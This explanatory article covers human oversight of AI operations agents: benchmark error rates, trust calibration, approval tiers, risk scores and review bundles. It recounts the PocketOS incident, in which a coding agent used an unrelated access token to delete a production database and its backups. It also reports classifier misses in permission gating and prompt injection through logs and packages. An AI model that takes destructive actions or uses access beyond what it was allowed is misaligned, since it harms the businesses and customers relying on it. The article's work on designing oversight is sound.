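# Human oversight of AI operations agents: review bundles, uncertainty signals and handover

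## What operations agents do and what their reviewers must decide

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates faults in networks, cloud services or other IT systems and proposes or carries out fixes. Recent agents use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which engineers connect to monitoring tools and sometimes to the controls of the live system. On-call engineers, who respond to alerts at any hour, used to do all of this work themselves. In many designs, one of them now acts as the reviewer, who must approve, change or reject each specific change the agent proposes, such as restarting a service or undoing a recent software release.

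### From reading to acting

To begin an investigation, an agent can search logs (lines of text that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements over time, such as the share of failed requests) and traces (records of a single request's path through the services that handle it). It can also read tickets, the history of recent changes, and runbooks, the written procedures a team keeps for known problems. But Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, that different failures can produce nearly the same metrics, that traces cover only a sample of requests, and that runbooks become outdated as systems change. Logs can also contain customer input, which an attacker can use to feed instructions to the agent.

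The agent uses this material to diagnose the problem and then propose an action, such as restarting a component, moving traffic elsewhere, switching off a feature or editing a configuration file. It very often proposes a rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change. To carry out a proposal, the agent calls a tool that applies the change to the live system. Bilal and colleagues argue that each call should first pass through a gate that the agent cannot bypass, with automatic policy checks and, for many changes, a person's approval. The person should receive a structured review bundle rather than a chat transcript.

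Agents vary widely in how many of these steps they may take alone. The survey sorts them into four levels of authority, based on the tools they may use and the model they run on.

| Level | What the agent may do | The person's part | Evaluated systems in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only copilot | Search and summarise records, suggest queries | Diagnose the fault, choose the fix and apply it | 1 |
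| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries, compare possible causes, report the likeliest | Judge the diagnosis, choose the fix and apply it | 7 |
| Planner-executor with limited write access | Draft changes and apply permitted kinds through restricted tools | Approve, change or reject proposals | 5 |
| Closed-loop controller | Detect, fix and verify continuously within a narrow set of actions | Set the limits, monitor, audit, step in | 0 |

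A copilot's mistakes mostly waste time or mislead, but a planner-executor can break something. As the stakes rise, the reviewer's task changes from judging what has happened, when reading an analyst's report, to judging what will happen if a proposed change goes ahead. The second judgement requires situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to come next. At the closed-loop level, reviewers may have nothing to approve for weeks, and Bilal and colleagues warn that people lose situation awareness and intervene late after long periods in which the automation has worked correctly.

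### How often agents get it right

A reviewer has more mistakes to catch when the agent is wrong more often. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure agents' error rates, and their results differ widely.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 90 problems in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. The problems were built on live test systems, and the agents used models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Depending on the agent, the model and the amount of background noise, the agents diagnosed the problem correctly in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and fixed it in 40.4% to 78.5%. The best combination did both in 60.7% of runs.

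Whether an agent's fix works depends only partly on whether its diagnosis was correct. After a correct diagnosis, the fix still failed in 11% to 32% of runs. After a wrong one, it worked in 22% to 62%, sometimes because the agent matched a familiar symptom to a standard remedy and sometimes because it kept trying. Confirming the diagnosis therefore gives a reviewer some evidence about the fix, but the reviewer still has to check it. One agent averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, against 1.88 after a correct one, none of which needed human approval. With a reviewer in place, each attempt could require another decision.

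Unfamiliar faults were harder to diagnose and fix. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had a 60.8% success rate at doing both on problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 28.2% on 13 problems of kinds those benchmarks lacked. When the fault was a failing disk, the agents blamed the application's code and never proposed examining the disk. Thirteen problems is a small sample, however, and Claude Code's success rate on them rose to 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which should have lowered it.

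An agent can also name the correct cause without finishing its investigation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) scored eleven models on 754 cases across two test applications, and the best root-cause accuracy was 0.78 on one and 0.68 on the other. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases on the two applications. When that evidence is missing, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent guessed correctly.

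The lowest figures come from *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which put agents in charge of a running service for 90 minutes while about sixty faults arrived, with roughly six active at any time. The score gives equal weight to linking alerts to a fault, locating the cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and a rule-based script with no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

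Much of the gap between 78.5% and 2.4% comes from differences in set-up. SREGym allowed up to 30 minutes for each problem. SRE-Marathon removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, gave the agent turns of under two minutes, and used a schedule designed to be harsher than a normal hour of operations. It also kept spending below $8 a run. Neither benchmark tested the strongest models available by the end of 2026, so the best current agents would probably do better on both.

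Tian and colleagues compared each agent with doing nothing. With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the ten methods left users with 24% to 51% more failed or slow requests than no action. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods did better than no action. Each figure averages runs on only three applications, so some of this may be chance, but reviewers should still consider doing nothing as an option.

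### An invented example: the checkout rollback

In this invented example, an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service at 14:00. By 14:10 a typical checkout takes three seconds, up from half a second, and an alert fires. Orders still go through. The agent, a planner-executor, finds the release in the deployment history and uses traces to locate the delay inside the checkout service. It proposes rolling back to the previous version and sends the proposal to the on-call engineer.

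The agent correctly identified the release as the cause of the slowdown. But the release also changed the database schema, which defines the tables and columns that store the shop's orders. The orders table now has a required column that the previous version of the software never fills. Rolling back replaces the software but leaves the database as it is, so the old version would start up and respond quickly but fail to save any orders. The agent did not open the record of the schema change, and its proposal does not mention the change.

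Rollback is usually a good idea, which makes this case awkward. Ghosh and colleagues (2022), whom Tian and colleagues cite, traced 39.5% of high-severity incidents at a large cloud service to bugs in code or configuration, and undoing the latest change is an obvious response to those. In one SRE-Marathon run, a checkout service failed because its settings pointed to the wrong software build. The agent rolled it back three minutes later and the service recovered. An engineer who has approved twenty rollbacks like that one has decent grounds for approving the next. However, Bilal and colleagues class schema changes as high-risk because they can alter assumptions that the rest of the system depends on, and in this case a schema change underlies what looks like a routine rollback.

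Besides approving or rejecting the proposal, the engineer could make the new column optional before rolling back, which would make the proposal safe, or take over the incident and look for the slow code.

### Four outcomes of a review

A proposal is sound if it should go ahead and harmful if it should not. In the checkout case, the same rollback would be sound if the release had not changed the schema. Leaving aside cases where the reviewer changes the proposal or takes over, a review has four possible outcomes, because the reviewer can approve or reject either a sound proposal or a harmful one.

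| | The proposal is sound | The proposal is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer approves** | Correct approval: checkout is fast again | Miss: the shop stops recording orders |
| **The reviewer rejects** | False rejection: customers keep waiting | Correct rejection: checkout stays slow, orders survive |

The wording of the proposal could be identical in both columns. What separates them is a fact about the database.

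"Harmful" here includes changes that only waste time. In another SRE-Marathon run, Claude Code identified the failing service but tried two useless configuration changes, and then a patch that the policy checks blocked, before it reached the correct rollback. The rollback came too late to take effect before the benchmark removed the fault. Approving either configuration change would have been a miss, even though neither broke anything new.

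Over-trust means relying on the agent more than its reliability warrants, which leads to misses. Under-trust means relying on it less than is warranted, which leads to false rejections and delay. The two kinds of error need separate counts because the percentage of correct decisions doesn't show how many of each a reviewer made. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposals are sound and the other 20 are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything is right 80% of the time but lets through all 20 harmful changes. A reviewer who rejects everything has no misses but blocks 80 useful repairs.

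A single miss does not prove over-trust either. The definitions describe how someone relies on an agent across many decisions, and a careful reviewer will sometimes approve a harmful proposal because they could not see the decisive fact.

Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. In the checkout case, the engineer could open the release record and find the schema change within a minute. An engineer who approves the rollback without looking, because the agent recommends it and lists no risks, shows both forms of the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research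 centre at Georgetown University, cites harms in other settings that range from false legal accusations to death.

### Trust that matches reliability

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean its neglect or under-use. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that these often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the real event is. They also described automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and the human role becomes a by-product. The job of a reviewer who only clicks "approve" on whatever the agent could not finish alone would fit that description.

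Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explained misuse and disuse through trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent will help with one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. People who trust automation beyond its capability tend to misuse it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. People who trust automation less than its capability warrants tend to disuse it, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The goal is therefore to match trust to capability, because simply raising or lowering trust would replace one error with the other.

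Lee and See call this match calibration, a word that engineers also use for the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Besides matching capability on average, trust should have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it depends on the particular function and moment. Given the SREGym results, someone who gives Claude Code the same moderate trust on every fault will probably under-trust it on familiar application problems and over-trust it on failing disks. In the checkout case, an engineer with well-matched trust might approve the agent's restarts after a quick look but take longer over anything released together with a schema change.

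Trust also differs from reliance, which is behaviour. Lee and See stress that workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability affect how closely reliance follows trust. An engineer with six open incidents may approve a rollback they do not particularly trust, because they have no time to check it. Telling that engineer to be more sceptical would achieve little, but assigning a second engineer might help.

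### How little direct evidence there is

Almost none of this research on trust involved operations agents. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and based their survey on 185 sources. Of these, 28 directly evaluated a language model on operations work, and only 13 of those evaluated an operational system rather than a benchmark, a general framework or a safety test. Seven of the 13 drew on production incidents or other operational cases, five ran in controlled settings and one was an early live prototype. None tested the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

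There is even less research on the people who review the agents' work. The survey found no study that focused mainly on how well people perform when they use an operations agent over a long period. In a few studies, engineers rated how correct or readable the agent's diagnosis was, and in one, operators confirmed that the system had understood their request. These ratings don't measure how often a tired engineer approves a harmful change after months of using the tool. The survey is limited because its team did not have two people code each source independently and because companies do not publish everything they run. Recoding the sources might move one or two between categories, but it would be unlikely to uncover a missing body of research on reviewers.

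Much of the evidence on how people supervise automation comes from aircraft, cars, hospitals and control rooms. Bilal and colleagues sensibly use such findings to suggest hypotheses or design requirements, but not as proof that an operations agent meets them.

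## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

When every action needs approval, reviewers face a long run of routine requests and often start approving them without looking, so a harmful one can go through. A team therefore has to decide which actions an agent may take alone, which must wait for a person and which the agent may never take.

### Four properties of an action

Four properties help a team decide whether an action needs a person's approval. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly. The number of users affected limits how much damage a mistake can do. Novelty is how much the change differs from ones the team has already made safely. Test coverage is the share of the code and behaviour involved in the change that the team's tests exercise.

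Bilal and colleagues combine three of these into a risk score for a proposed change, Δ:

Risk(Δ) = α·Blast(Δ) + β·Novelty(Δ) + γ·(1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast, short for "blast radius", estimates the potential impact, for example from the number of devices or users involved. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts. Besides running policy checks, their gate would block any change that breaks a required property of the system or scores above a threshold that depends on the agent's level of authority. They also suggest a separate cap on how many users one action may affect, so that good scores on the other terms can't offset a very large blast radius.

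Suppose a team scores each term from 0 to 1 and takes the average as the risk. Restarting one of twenty checkout servers might score 0.05 for blast radius, 0.1 for novelty and 0.1 for missing coverage, which gives a risk of 0.08. The rollback in the checkout example affects every customer, so its blast radius is 1, and it looks routine, so its novelty is 0.1. The old version passed all its tests at release, but none of them saved an order to the new version of the orders table. If coverage refers to the behaviour that the rollback will affect, as Bilal and colleagues define it, missing coverage is 1 and the risk is 0.70. A team that looked only at the test results would put missing coverage at 0 and the risk at 0.37.

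The score has no term for reversibility, which is a serious gap. Deleting a month of old backups affects no users today, and the team may have a well-tested script for it, so it could score 0.07, slightly less than the restart. The damage appears only when someone needs a backup. A team could stretch "blast radius" to include future losses, but requiring approval for every irreversible action, whatever its score, would be simpler. Bilal and colleagues offer the formula as a template for each team to calibrate, and give no evidence that high scores predict incidents.

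### Approval tiers that cloud providers document

Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends three tiers based on risk and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions go ahead while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. AWS advises teams to enforce the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, and to run an automated check first so that reviewers mainly see ambiguous cases.

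AWS also warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if a reviewer is away and the request has no time limit. After a timeout, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. During an incident, the safe default may be hard to identify because doing nothing can also cause harm. For example, customers keep waiting if nobody answers the request to roll back the checkout service.

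Microsoft's commercial operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, sorts actions by type of command. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent runs read commands freely in Review mode but asks for approval before any write command, while in Autonomous mode it runs write commands without approval. It never runs delete or remove commands, so a person has to delete resources through the Azure website. Teams can easily enforce and audit this rule, but the type of command is only a rough guide to its effect. For example, restarting a web app and granting someone new access rights are both write commands, though granting access could do much more damage.

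A command can also do things that its name doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) addresses this by running each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and giving an automated approver a short report of what changed. It describes a database migration command that also dropped three tables, and a deployment tool that also overwrote source code. The user had asked for both commands, and Claude Code's automated check let both through. The sandbox report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough reason to block the migration. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it. A production database with live traffic would be much harder to copy, but teams should still sort actions by their effects where they can determine them.

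For the invented online shop, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Customers affected | Novelty | Test coverage | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of twenty checkout servers | Yes, within a minute | Up to 5%, briefly | Low | High | Autonomous |
| Switch off product recommendations | Yes, at once | All, mildly | Low | High | Notify |
| Roll back the checkout release | The software, yes; unsaved orders, no | All | Looks low | None with the new schema | Approve |
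| Delete the volume that holds the orders | No | All | High | None | Never by the agent |

The rollback is hard to classify. The team can reinstall the newer version, but customers who tried to order in the meantime may not come back. A team that considers only whether it can reinstall will call the rollback reversible and may let the agent do it without approval.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a separate testing environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched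 for an access token, which it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. A single request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the live data and the volume's backups in nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

The next morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS could not undo the deletion on its own, and for three days it did not know whether anyone could. Railway eventually recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

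The deletion would have scored badly on all four properties if the gate had known what the volume was. Aquino (2026) reported in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and production. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence of the cause, but the mistake is easy to make. An agent that confuses production with staging will also underestimate the blast radius of its actions, so the gate should take that estimate from the infrastructure's records.

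Crane had also given the agent written safety rules, but they did not prevent the deletion. Crane argues that such rules are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the access tokens and in the API, the interface through which programs send requests to Railway. There is little controlled evidence comparing written rules with enforced limits. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared them on four coding agents, but 15 runs per condition were too few to settle several of its questions. But the argument for enforcement doesn't really depend on such results, because an agent can't use a permission that its token lacks.

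Railway's account of the incident suggests another remedy, which is to allow time to undo a deletion. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a request through the API took effect at once. Railway announced the same 48-hour window for the API on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so the window would probably have saved the data without any reviewer. A reviewer would have had to recognise from a volume's ID that it held production data, whereas an undo window only requires someone to notice within two days that the database has gone.

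### How often people stop a dangerous command

Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. The largest test of whether people use such confirmations well comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares two ways of controlling the company's coding agent. In manual mode, a person approves or rejects each command. In auto mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, checks commands and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

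Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

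Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit could explain the decline. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the faster and less careful ones.

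In ordinary use, people reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with its individual steps, which is a reason to ask for approval of plans. However, someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the higher rate doesn't show that people find more dangers in plans. A plan also can't include commands that the agent generates only after work begins. At PocketOS, for example, Cursor's task was routine, and the deletion came up only after the credential problem.

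Many users remove the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Asking for too many approvals may therefore lead users to turn them all off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual mode for riskier work. It also covers only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

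### Limits and criticism of the study

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to support a change it was already making. The testers had no stake in the code and were not responsible for a live service. The study also gives no rate of false rejections for either side, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills this gap. It reports an earlier test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

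The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a third-party package's normal-looking instructions to install a second, malicious package. His preferred solution is to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

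An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, has since found that auto mode's miss rate was significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported, largely because auto mode does not check some file edits. The test used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the possible damage were not. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rate in everyday use is probably lower. But operations work has plenty of similar ambiguity. For example, the request "Clean up the old volumes" doesn't specify which volumes are old.

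Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The recommendation makes sense if an engineer reviewing one important change to a familiar system does much better than a tester facing a fiftieth prompt about someone else's code. That seems likely, but the study did not measure it.

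### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Research on other tasks gives some idea of when a reviewer improves on an AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

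People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. When the same set-up was used with pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

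In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. On this evidence, a team should send reviewers the kinds of action that they judge better than the agent does. For example, an engineer who knows about next week's product launch may well be better than the agent at deciding whether to take a server out of service, but probably won't be better at spotting a wrong digit in a thousand-line configuration.

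Two later papers qualify the average result of the 2024 analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the 74 papers in the analysis and argues that researchers neglected human learning. Reviewers who find out which of their decisions were right may get better at knowing when to overrule the AI, and a short experiment without feedback would not detect this improvement.

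The original team then repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the team warns that other features of those experiments could be responsible.

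Both analyses cover many kinds of tasks, and none of the findings described here comes from an operations team. They also measure average performance, which can be a poor guide when some errors do much more harm than others. A reviewer who stops one PocketOS-style deletion may save the company, even if they also wrongly block ten restarts and so lower the average.

### The value of one review

To take costs into account, a team can estimate what a single review is worth:

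Value = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·D − c

Here p is the chance that the proposal is harmful, h is the catch rate (the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops), and L is the loss avoided by stopping one. f is the false-rejection rate (the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses), D is the cost of withholding a sound action, and c is the cost of the review. The formula leaves out cases where the reviewer improves the proposal.

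This example uses h = 13.6% and f = 3% from Anthropic's figures and assumes that L = $95,000, D = $5,000 and c = $20. These values show how the formula works and are not estimates for any real service. The 3% is the share of all requests that users reject, including harmful ones, so it probably overstates f.

If 2% of proposals are harmful, a review prevents an expected loss of $258 but costs $147 in false rejections and $20 in reviewer time, for a net gain of about $91. If only 0.01% are harmful, a review prevents about $1 of expected loss and its costs barely change, for a net loss of about $169. At that rate, a review would lose about $19 even if the reviewer never rejected a sound proposal. With these values, review pays for itself once more than about 1.3% of proposals are harmful.

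| Illustrative case | p | h | L | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2% | 13.6% | $95,000 | +$91 |
| Harm is very rare | 0.01% | 13.6% | $95,000 | −$169 |
| Early in a session | 2% | 17% | $95,000 | +$156 |
| After 50 prompts | 2% | 5% | $95,000 | −$72 |
| The action is easy to undo | 2% | 13.6% | $5,000 | −$153 |
| An automated check has already run | 0.22% | 5.2% | $95,000 | −$159 |

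The table shows that asking for approval too often can make later reviews less valuable. If 50 routine prompts lower the catch rate from 17% to 5%, a later review goes from being worth $156 to losing $72. The formula misses this effect because it values each review separately, so a team that uses it should ask for approval of fewer low-risk actions than the result suggests.

The last row assumes that an automated check stops 89% of the harmful proposals before anyone sees them. About 0.22% of the remaining proposals are then harmful, and these are the ones that were hard for the check to detect. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or 5.2%. At that rate, a quick human review would be worth adding only if the loss at stake were at least about $1.5 million. Some irreversible actions would cost that much, but restarting a server normally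 would not.

A more careful review can change this result. With the starting values, suppose an engineer spends $200 of time on a proposal instead of $20. The engineer would need to catch only about 23% of harmful proposals to match the original gain of $91, and at 60% the review would be worth about $793. Nobody has measured the catch rate of engineers who review an operations agent this carefully, so a team would have to measure its own rate.

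Teams also need to estimate p for each kind of action. They can start from how often similar changes have caused incidents, and may adjust that rate using the agent's stated confidence if that confidence has proved reliable. In SREGym, agents' fixes failed in more than a fifth of runs, so the 2% used here may be far too low for unfamiliar faults. But most failed fixes would cost much less than $95,000. A team should estimate p and L for the same kind of failure, because knowing how often a restart does nothing useful is little help in estimating the chance that a deletion destroys the order history.

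## What to put in a review bundle

Once a team has decided that an action needs approval, it has to decide what to show the reviewer. Bilal and colleagues propose a review bundle with six parts:

R = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(E))

Δ is the proposed change. Pre lists the preconditions, which must be true for the change to work, and Checks lists validations such as policy rules and trial runs. Canary is the plan for trying the change on a small scale first, and Rollback is the plan for when and how to undo the change. E, the evidence trace, records each tool call the agent made and its output. Ptrs(E) are evidence pointers, which link claims in the bundle to entries in the trace. A team can score, archive and replay a bundle in this form.

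A proposal can look convincing without the information a reviewer needs. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), which describes AI agents that help to release software, includes a sample proposal for a rollback. The proposal has a confidence score of 0.91, a trace ID, a field for a rationale and two pieces of evidence: response times above 200 milliseconds and a 3.2% rise in errors. Both pieces of evidence show that something is wrong, but neither helps a reviewer judge whether a rollback would fix it. In the paper's design, software can approve such a rollback without a person only in a canary environment, where a mistake reaches few users. Anywhere else, a person may have to decide, and this proposal would give them very little help.

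### The change and its preconditions

The description of the change should let the reviewer work out exactly what will be different afterwards, and where. "Roll back checkout" is too vague, because it leaves out the version, the number of servers, and whether the configuration and the database go back too. Bilal and colleagues ask for a structured comparison of before and after, with a list of targets. The list can reveal that an action is aimed at the wrong system. At PocketOS, a target list drawn from the infrastructure's own records would probably have shown "production" next to the volume's ID.

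Two different changes can both satisfy a request and pass every check, yet make the system behave differently. This happens in networks when two rules overlap and the request doesn't establish which takes priority. Bilal and colleagues argue that the agent should then ask a person which behaviour they want before it drafts the change. The system must execute exactly the action the reviewer approved.

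Preconditions help the reviewer judge whether the change can work in the system as it is now. A useful precondition is specific enough to turn out false, unlike "the previous version is available", which is true of almost every proposal. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* explains that software may work in either of two versions and still fail during or after the move from one to the other. Three weeks of trouble-free running therefore don't show that an old version is safe to bring back. The precondition has to connect the old version with the current state of everything around it, as in "the old version can write to the current schema".

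Each precondition also needs a query that tests it. A second survey of operations agents, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), starts its sequence for a safe change with this query. Dependency analysis, a dry run where possible, approval and a limited first application follow. The system should run the query again just before it executes the change, because another team might release something while the reviewer is still reading.

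### Checks that run outside the model

The completed checks give the reviewer evidence for the change that does not depend on the agent's judgement. An agent's statement that "I have verified that this rollback is safe" is weak evidence because it comes from the same model that proposed the rollback. An agent that missed the schema change while investigating may well miss it again when reviewing its own work. A second language model that reads the same summary adds little, and Zhao and colleagues list agreement between agents that share a false assumption as a distinct failure mode.

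Network engineers already use better checks, whose results don't depend on how well the agent has argued for the change. A survey by Bilal and colleagues describes Batfish, which works out from a proposed configuration how the network would forward traffic, so that engineers can test the configuration before deploying it. VeriFlow sits between a network's controller and its devices and blocks unsafe rules. The survey also reports that language models used alone wrote unreliable router configurations, and that combining them with verifiers and repair loops produced correct ones.

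Such a check still covers only the properties someone built into it. It can also fail because of outdated input or a bug in the checker. In the checkout example, "Tests: passed" would hide that the old version's tests ran against the old schema. Listing the version, schema and test date would reveal this.

### The canary plan

A canary limits how much damage a mistake can do before someone notices. "Roll out gradually and monitor" is a weak plan because it sets no size, duration or stopping point. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is about agents that modify themselves, but its requirements also suit operations. A canary needs an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it, and the change under test must stay frozen while the canary runs.

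The plan also has to measure the right thing. Suppose the shop has 20 checkout servers and handles 200 checkout attempts a minute, and the agent rolls back one server for five minutes. That server receives about 50 attempts. If every order fails but the canary measures only response time, the rollback looks like a success and the agent extends it to the other 19 servers. A canary set to stop at the third failed order would stop after about 20 seconds.

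Smaller problems are harder to detect. If 1% of orders normally fail for unrelated reasons, a limit of three failures in 50 attempts stops a healthy change about 1.4% of the time. But if the change raises the failure rate to 5%, the same canary catches it only about 46% of the time. A reviewer who sees the expected number of attempts can judge whether five minutes is long enough.

Some changes can't be tried on a small scale first. An alteration to the orders table, for example, applies to the whole table at once, and the plan should state this. Other changes are safe once complete but unsafe partway through. Bilal and colleagues point out that the rollout of a correct network configuration can pass through stages in which traffic loops or is lost, so the checks have to pass at every stage.

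### Rollback triggers and steps

The reviewer also needs to know what will happen if the change goes wrong. Even a proposed rollback needs a plan for returning to the newer version. An instruction such as "Revert if problems occur" leaves someone to decide during an incident what counts as a problem. Bilal and colleagues ask for triggers, time limits, actions and queries to confirm the result.

AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends that rollback start automatically on conditions set in advance. According to *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback*, AWS's configuration service, AppConfig, restores the previous configuration when a chosen alarm fires and also when the alarm has insufficient data. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it a broken monitor looks the same as a healthy service.

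Rollback triggers can miss harmful changes and reverse healthy ones. In a hypothetical test by Bilal and colleagues, rollback starts for 18 of 20 harmful changes (90%) and 2 of 20 healthy ones (10%). A reviewer would learn almost nothing from the overall rollback rate of 50%.

A success message from the tool that made a change doesn't confirm that the service has recovered. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment release that gradually fills its servers' memory. Payments slow down, so the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting a server brings response times down for a while but leaves the fault in place. Rolling back the release removes the fault, but the service has recovered only when response times and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable level.

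A good rollback plan also lists actions that can't be undone, such as sent emails. If the shop charges cards before it saves orders, the plan for rolling back the checkout should include refunds.

### What an evidence pointer must include

An evidence pointer lets the reviewer open the record behind a claim and check whether it supports the claim. The claim "Logs show database errors" has no pointer. A link to a live dashboard isn't much better, because the graph may have changed by the time the reviewer opens it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams not count an explanation as evidence unless it makes a check possible.

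Bilal and colleagues ask for four kinds of information, shown here with examples from the checkout case:

| The pointer includes | What the reviewer can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source: the system, the query and the row or line | Open the same record | Column list of the live orders table |
| Time: the period the data covers | See whether it covers the fault | Response times from 13:50 to 14:10 |
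| Freshness: when the agent read it, and whether a newer version exists | Spot evidence that is out of date | Read at 14:12, after the 14:00 release |
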